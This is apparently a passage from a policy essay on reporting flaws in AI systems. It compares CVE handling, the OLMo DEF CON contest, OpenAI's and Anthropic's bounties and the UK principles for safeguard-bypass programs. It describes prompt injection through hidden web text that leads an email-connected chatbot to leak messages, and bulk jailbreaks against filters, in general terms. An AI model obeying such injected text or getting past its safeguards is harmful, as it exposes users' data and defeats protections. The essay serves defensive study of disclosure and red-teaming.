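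Their phrase "doomed to fail" overstates the evidence. The entries for GitLab and Amazon show that the CVE catalog can handle an attack on an AI product when someone can name the affected versions and offer an update. Several of their proposals also extend existing tools, such as model cards and lists of a system's components. Their argument is much stronger for weaknesses in the model itself, where there may be no clear owner, version or fix.

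Programs that accept only AI security problems will still receive reports they can't reproduce and flaws they can't fully fix. They need new procedures for those cases even if they never accept a report about bias, which weakens the case for protecting security programs from change.

### Agents and the cost of a strict boundary

A strict boundary causes the least trouble when a model only writes text. Once a model can send mail, run code or place orders, the same mistake can have very different effects. A prompt injection may produce nothing worse than a strange answer in a chatbot without tools, but it can leak private messages if the assistant has access to a mailbox.

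Security programs already accept many of these cases. *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story headlines are scarier than reality*, from the security company Expel, counts 50 CVE identifiers associated with Claude. Of its top three, one lets an attacker steal data and two let an attacker run commands. Users can fix all three by updating Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A researcher who can demonstrate an attack of this kind has a reasonable chance of having the report considered.

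People harmed without any attack are the most likely to lose out. Suppose a pharmacy lets an agent reorder its stock. The model confuses two strengths of a drug, and the agent orders the wrong one. Pharmacy staff don't notice, and a patient takes it. A security team could correctly reply to a report that there was no attacker and no vulnerability. If the developer's other channel accepts only complaints about offensive or misleading text, its staff could turn the report away because it concerns a faulty order. The patient may never have used the product and would have no reason to know that either channel exists.

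A strict boundary can also lead a security team to discard an early warning. Suppose someone reports in January that hidden text on a web page makes a chatbot ignore its user. The team closes the report because the chatbot can only answer. In March the developer connects the same model to email. The weakness now threatens confidentiality, but nobody reopens the report, and the person who sent it has no reason to send it again.

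Bieringer and colleagues expect agents to make reporting even harder. An agent may misbehave because of a state it reached after many steps, without any single malicious input, and it may combine several models. Someone trying to reproduce the failure would need to know which tools the agent had, what permissions it held and what it had already done. A chatbot's feedback form rarely collects these details, and a security form may screen out the reporter before collecting them.

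Developers can keep a strict definition of "vulnerability" without losing these reports. They could record the flaw as model behavior in January, note that the chatbot had no tools, and retest the flaw before connecting the chatbot to email. If the hidden text then made the chatbot leak a message, the security team would take over the case and decide whether it needed a CVE identifier.

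## What trial programs have shown

A few programs have invited outsiders to report flaws in how a model behaves, not only weaknesses in the software around it. The closest to broad-scope flaw reporting was a two-day contest on OLMo, an open language model, in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. OpenAI and Anthropic have since run programs on their own products, with much narrower rules.

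### The OLMo contest

The contest was a trial of the scheme that Cattell and colleagues had proposed earlier that year. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 participants wrote 200 flaw reports and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 in prize money. Many of the paper's authors, including Cattell and Ghosh, helped run the contest and wanted the idea to work, but they are frank about what went wrong.

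A flaw again meant a departure from the model's documented purpose, so participants had to show that OLMo's model card was wrong or lacked a necessary warning. Staff from the Allen Institute for AI, which develops OLMo, and from UL Research Institutes, a safety research organization, acted as the vendor. According to AI Village's *Strategies for GRT2 Participants*, they promised to pay for any report that made them change the card. Participants could appeal to the organizers. The suggested subjects were broad, including medical advice, scuba dive planning and toxic answers about groups that existing tests overlook, such as the Māori.

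The panel judged each report on whether the problem was important, whether the evidence supported it and whether it contradicted the card. Staff checked each report quickly and fully reviewed only those that passed. Most reports went back to their authors at the first stage, usually because they gave one example of a failure the panel already knew about without showing that it was systematic.

AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes* explains why one example wasn't enough. If a model behaves properly 99% of the time, someone who keeps trying will find a failure in about 100 attempts on average. That failure is consistent with the model working as well as its maker promised.

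One claim in the card was that OLMo would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. If that were true, OLMo would answer four or more out of 20 new such questions less than 2% of the time, so a report with four answers out of 20 would be good evidence against the claim. The contest's software recorded every prompt and response, so participants could not submit only the failures.

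### From single jailbreaks to systematic flaws

On the first day, participants were frustrated when the panel rejected their single prompts, so the panel added a $50 award for interesting examples and raised the full bounty to $500. McGregor and colleagues write that the small award "opened the floodgates" to jailbreaks, which people could produce in bulk. By the end of the day the panel had stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks, though one could still earn $500, but only if the participant showed a more general failure.

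One participant, a security engineer, objected to the change. After several discussions with the panel, he began to submit systematic evidence and won two $500 awards and a $1,000 bonus. He earned $2,350 in total, nearly a third of all the money paid. McGregor and colleagues think he would have given up without the early $50 awards, so they recommend keeping small awards but limiting them.

Shea-Blymyer, who won the prize for the best single report, had to make a similar adjustment. *How I Won DEF CON’s Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* describes starting with a jailbreak and being confused at first by the difference between a vulnerability and a flaw. Shea-Blymyer then attacked the model card instead of the model, asking OLMo to summarize laws that did not exist, such as a Nevada bill on "AI sanitation" for food trucks. OLMo invented their contents. The first version of the report had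 eight such prompts. The panel asked for 20, and then added a warning to the card that the model may give professional advice by accident and cannot replace a qualified professional.

Resolving a report by correcting the model's documentation avoids the objection that model behavior has no discrete fix, because a vendor can correct a document in minutes. But OLMo still invented laws after the documentation changed. McGregor and colleagues believe the warning in the model card makes harm to responsible users much less likely, which seems optimistic, since a lawyer in a hurry may never open the card. The panel also received jailbreaks that the safety team had not accounted for, and expected them to help improve the next versions of the model and its filter.

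### How many reports succeeded, and at what cost

McGregor and colleagues don't give the share of reports that the panel accepted, but the payments limit how many could have earned the full $500 bounty. Excluding the $1,000 bonus, payments totaled $6,400, enough for at most 12 full bounties, or 6% of the 200 reports. The real number was probably lower, because the panel also paid many $50 awards.

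They don't give the staff hours either. Observers from CSET (2024), a policy research center at Georgetown University, wrote that the judges worked nonstop all weekend and evaluated every report by hand. If ten judges had each worked 16 hours, that would average 48 minutes for each report and more than 13 hours for each one that earned $500.

A July 2023 test run at Howard University for the previous year's DEF CON contest provides a rare staffing figure. Participants sent a few hundred submissions in about an hour, and the organizers kept up with roughly one grader for every five participants, according to AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*. One person could do the triage, but final grades needed more than one. The organizer lacked the cultural background to grade some submissions. A standing program would receive reports more slowly, so the ratio wouldn't apply, but it would probably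 still need a second opinion on final grades.

The OLMo panel also struggled to judge reports that required expertise. Some answers were harmful only if the user meant harm, and others were illegal or taboo in one country but acceptable in another. On the second day, the organizers required reports in English because the judges had trouble grading those in Japanese and Korean. The panel could consult lawyers and other specialists at the conference, and McGregor and colleagues suspect that it coped partly because the participants were so similar. If a vendor can't judge reports about a supported use, such as legal advice, they advise it to consider prohibiting that use and training the model to refuse it.

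That advice is reasonable for a use few people need. If applied widely, it would let a developer reduce its duties by disclaiming medicine, law and hiring while people kept using the model for all three. Cattell and colleagues proposed a "common use" clause that would prevent this by keeping popular uses in scope even if the model's card disclaimed them.

The panel also found a mistake in its own setup. OLMo ran with WildGuard, a separate filter meant to block harmful requests. But the organizers had set up the filter so that flagging a request only sent OLMo an instruction to refuse, which didn't guarantee a refusal. This made jailbreaks easier, and many reports reflected this setup, though participants couldn't see how the two were connected. A developer that receives reports about a whole product has to find out which part failed, and a model card that covers only the model doesn't help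 much with that.

Some of the other problems came from haste, as the organizers planned the event in three months and joined four separate pieces of software to run it. Participants couldn't label answers as safe or unsafe within the system, so they described their judgments in free text. McGregor and colleagues consider a labeling tool the most powerful improvement they could make. They would also publish examples of successful reports and use reputation scores, since some participants made claims that their own data contradicted.

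### What a weekend contest can't settle

The OLMo contest supports the objection that checking reports about behavior takes a lot of skilled work. Its evidence on whether poor reports overwhelm a program is more mixed. Poor reports surged when the panel offered cash for single prompts, and the panel controlled the surge by raising the standard of proof without narrowing the subjects it accepted. That fits the view that payment rules matter more than the range of subjects, although the contest lasted only two days and the judges could talk to reporters in person.

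Despite the broad scope, the vast majority of reports concerned the filter, as one might expect from an audience of hackers. Few patients or job applicants go to DEF CON, so a program needs to do more than list medicine and hiring on its website to get reports from them.

The organizers had also made the model card easy to attack by including lofty claims that OLMo could not meet and leaving out warnings they expected participants to supply. A company with lawyers would write a more cautious card, and reporters would find less in it to contradict. The contest therefore shows that people can learn to argue from a model card, but it doesn't show that ordinary model cards contain enough material for them to do so.

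### OpenAI's six rewards

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, which mostly covers agents and excludes jailbreaks, is a standing program, so it is a better test of everyday reporting. A few days after the public launch, DIGIT counted two rewards, averaging $500. By June 2026 the total was still only six, and the average over the previous three months was $250, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*. The minimum reward is $250, so every payment in those three months must have been the minimum.

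According to the forum post, the program started in July 2025, but OpenAI announced the public program on March 25, 2026. A private phase before the launch would explain the difference, though the announcement doesn't mention one. Six rewards would be about two a month if counted from March 2026, or about one every two months if counted from July 2025.

Either rate is low compared with that of OpenAI's separate bounty for security vulnerabilities. That program had rewarded 409 reports, about 12 a month, between April 2023 and the launch of the safety program, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. It also started faster. One day after it opened, Fortune (2023) counted 14 vulnerabilities, with an average payment of $1,287.50.

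There are several possible reasons for so few safety rewards. OpenAI's agents may be hard to hijack, which is the most likely explanation according to the forum post. The rules may be strict, particularly the 50% threshold for attacks on agents. Few people may be looking for flaws, since many users have never heard of the program and a skilled tester who spent 20 hours on a $250 finding would earn $12.50 an hour. The forum post also raises the possibility that OpenAI interprets its rules narrowly to save money.

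The number of rewards isn't enough to tell which of these explanations is right. Six rewards could come from 600 reports of which 1% qualified, or from 12 reports of which half did. The first case would point to strict rules or poor reports, and the second to a lack of reporters. OpenAI may also move a report to its security program, where any reward would presumably count toward that program's total.

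OpenAI could clear up much of this by publishing how many reports it received, how many people sent them, and why it rejected some of those reports. To show that its systems are strong, it would also need some measure of how hard people tried to break them.

### Results of Anthropic's jailbreak bounties

Anthropic's first jailbreak bounty tested the filters that Cunningham and colleagues later improved. Anthropic reported that 183 active participants spent a total of more than 3,000 hours over two months trying to get the model to answer ten forbidden questions.

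A public challenge with eight levels followed in February 2025. Four teams passed every level and earned $55,000 in total, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. One team used a universal jailbreak, another used a borderline universal one, and two needed several different jailbreaks. Anthropic later mentioned one universal jailbreak from its bounty on these early filters. This was evidently the one from February, so the 183 earlier participants apparently found none.

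In 2026 Anthropic ran a public and a private bounty on Claude Fable 5, and SC Media reported the results. The table compares the two bounties with the earlier programs.

| Bounty | Recorded effort | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| First bounty | 183 people, over 3,000 hours | Apparently 0 |
| February 2025 challenge | 339 people, over 300,000 chats | 1 |
| Fable 5, public | About 100,000 attempts, 1,000 hours | 0 |
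| Fable 5, private | 2,000 submissions | 0 |

The public Fable 5 bounty produced two jailbreaks for specific tasks, which Anthropic described as simpler and useful for both harmless and harmful purposes.

These figures include failed attempts, so they make the strength of the safeguards easier to judge than OpenAI's payout record does. They still depend on how good the testers are. After the alleged jailbreak that led to the shutdown of Fable 5, 0DIN, an outside bounty program that pays for jailbreaks in many companies' models, announced that it already had 11 for that model. 0DIN reported this count itself and benefits from such news, and the 11 may not be universal jailbreaks. But people outside a developer's bounty program may know things that its participants don't.

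Anthropic's experience also weakens the claim that engineers can't fix the problems raised in reports about model behavior. Further testing of its first filters exposed two broad types of attack they missed, partly because one filter checked the user's messages and another checked the model's answers. Anthropic replaced them with a filter that checks both together. In tests with human attackers, this cut successful jailbreaks by more than half, but it required 50% more computation. Anthropic then added a lighter first check, so that the combined filter examines only suspicious conversations. The final system adds about 1% to the computation needed to run the model, compared with 23.7% for the first generation, and it refuses 0.05% of harmless requests.

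Anthropic doesn't specify how much of the improvement came from bounty participants and how much from hired testers. It was also limited to a filter for a few dangerous subjects. Nobody has shown a comparable gain from reports of flattery, biased scores or wrong drug doses, where a filter would have to recognize a bad answer that looks ordinary.

The private Fable 5 bounty suggests how much work unproductive reports can cause, even when a company chooses the participants. Reading its 2,000 submissions at ten minutes each would have taken a person 333 hours and turned up no jailbreak. Software can do much of that reading when a program uses a fixed list of questions, but it could not if the program invited reports of anything harmful.

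Anthropic has published a draft scale for rating the severity of cyber jailbreaks alongside its open program for reporting them. It says developers and governments have had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. A public scale would have helped the OLMo panel, which had to decide severity on the spot, and it lets reporters predict how the company will grade their reports. Anthropic's scale covers only attacks on computer systems, where people can at least compare a model's help with what a skilled hacker could do alone.

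### The UK's principles for bypass programs

In September 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AI Security Institute (AISI) published principles for programs that take reports of safeguard bypasses (jailbreaks and similar ways around a model's protections). AISI's *From bugs to bypasses* presents the work as an adaptation of vulnerability disclosure. The principles cover programs whether or not they pay for reports. According to Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, the principles draw on the NCSC's existing guidance for software, AISI's evaluations of AI safeguards and its experience judging a public contest to attack AI agents.

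Infosecurity Magazine summarizes three recommendations:

- Define the scope clearly, so that participants know what counts as success.
- Review the system internally and deal with the weaknesses found before opening the program.
- Make reports easy to track and reproduce, for example with unique identifiers and tools for copying and sharing them.

The OLMo contest, held a year earlier, shows the reasons for all three. The panel changed its payment rules partway through, which annoyed people who had worked under the old ones. An internal review might have caught the weak connection between OLMo and WildGuard before participants spent a weekend reporting its effects. But the complete log of prompts and responses worked well.

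The two agencies also warned that triage and management could add significant overhead. Opening a program doesn't by itself make a model safer. A developer should first have mature security management and a working disclosure process, or its staff may mishandle the bypasses that people report.

This is a stronger objection to a hasty broad program than to broad scope itself. A company that invites reports and then ignores them may be worse off than one that never asked. Reporters have spent their time and revealed a weakness for nothing, as Barton-Cooper did with SpaceXAI. Larger safety budgets don't guarantee an answer either. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that a researcher working with CERT staff at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute described several ways around Anthropic's safeguards in July. The researcher complains that the company doesn't answer emails about them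 and that one still works. This is the researcher's account, but it describes the kind of failure the UK agencies had in mind.

A developer can act on the warning by expanding in stages. It might first accept reports about one subject, such as medical answers, measure how long staff take to reply, and add reports about hiring decisions once staff can keep up. The UK principles concern safeguard bypasses, so they give no guidance on how to do this for other flaws, such as a biased hiring score produced without a bypass.

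The NCSC and AISI left several questions to further research: what rewards participants need, how public a program should be, how developers should cooperate on attacks that transfer between models, and how to rate a bypass without knowing where people will use the model. The OLMo panel faced the last problem on its first day, and Anthropic's severity scale is an early attempt to solve it for one subject.

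### Staff hours, leaks and harm prevented

None of these programs measured the benefits and burdens that supporters and critics of broad scope disagree about. Anthropic's figures on participants' hours show how hard its safeguards are to break, but not how long its staff spent on the reports. Microsoft's estimate that ruling out a false report takes an hour is for software. The forum post recommends that developers study whether their safety bounties help at all, since the effect may be negligible.

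The simplest missing figure is staff hours per useful finding, where "useful" could mean that the developer changed something because of the report. Suppose a narrow program takes 400 hours a month and yields 10 useful findings, while a broad one takes 900 hours and yields 18. The average rises only from 40 hours per finding to 50, but widening the scope takes 500 more hours for eight more findings, or more than 62 hours each.

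A developer could collect both sets of figures from one broad program. Staff would record the time they spent on each report and whether the narrow rules would have accepted it. The comparison would be imperfect, because a wider invitation attracts different people and may slow the security reports. Opening the broad program for only some products at first would help show those effects.

Leaks are harder to count because a company may never learn of one. A coordinator could word each recipient's copy of a report slightly differently, then trace a leaked copy to its source. Even then, finding no leaks would prove little at first. If a program shared 200 reports and none leaked, the true leak rate could still be as high as about 1.5% per report.

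Harm prevented is the hardest to measure, since it depends on what would have happened without the report. Suppose people ask a chatbot 200,000 questions about insulin each month, and one answer in a thousand gives a wrong dose. After a report, the developer reduces the error rate to one in ten thousand, so the chatbot gives 180 fewer wrong answers a month. If the developer's own tests would have found the problem three months later, the report prevented 540 wrong answers. To estimate how many patients were spared harm, someone would also have to find out how many people follow the chatbot's advice without checking it.
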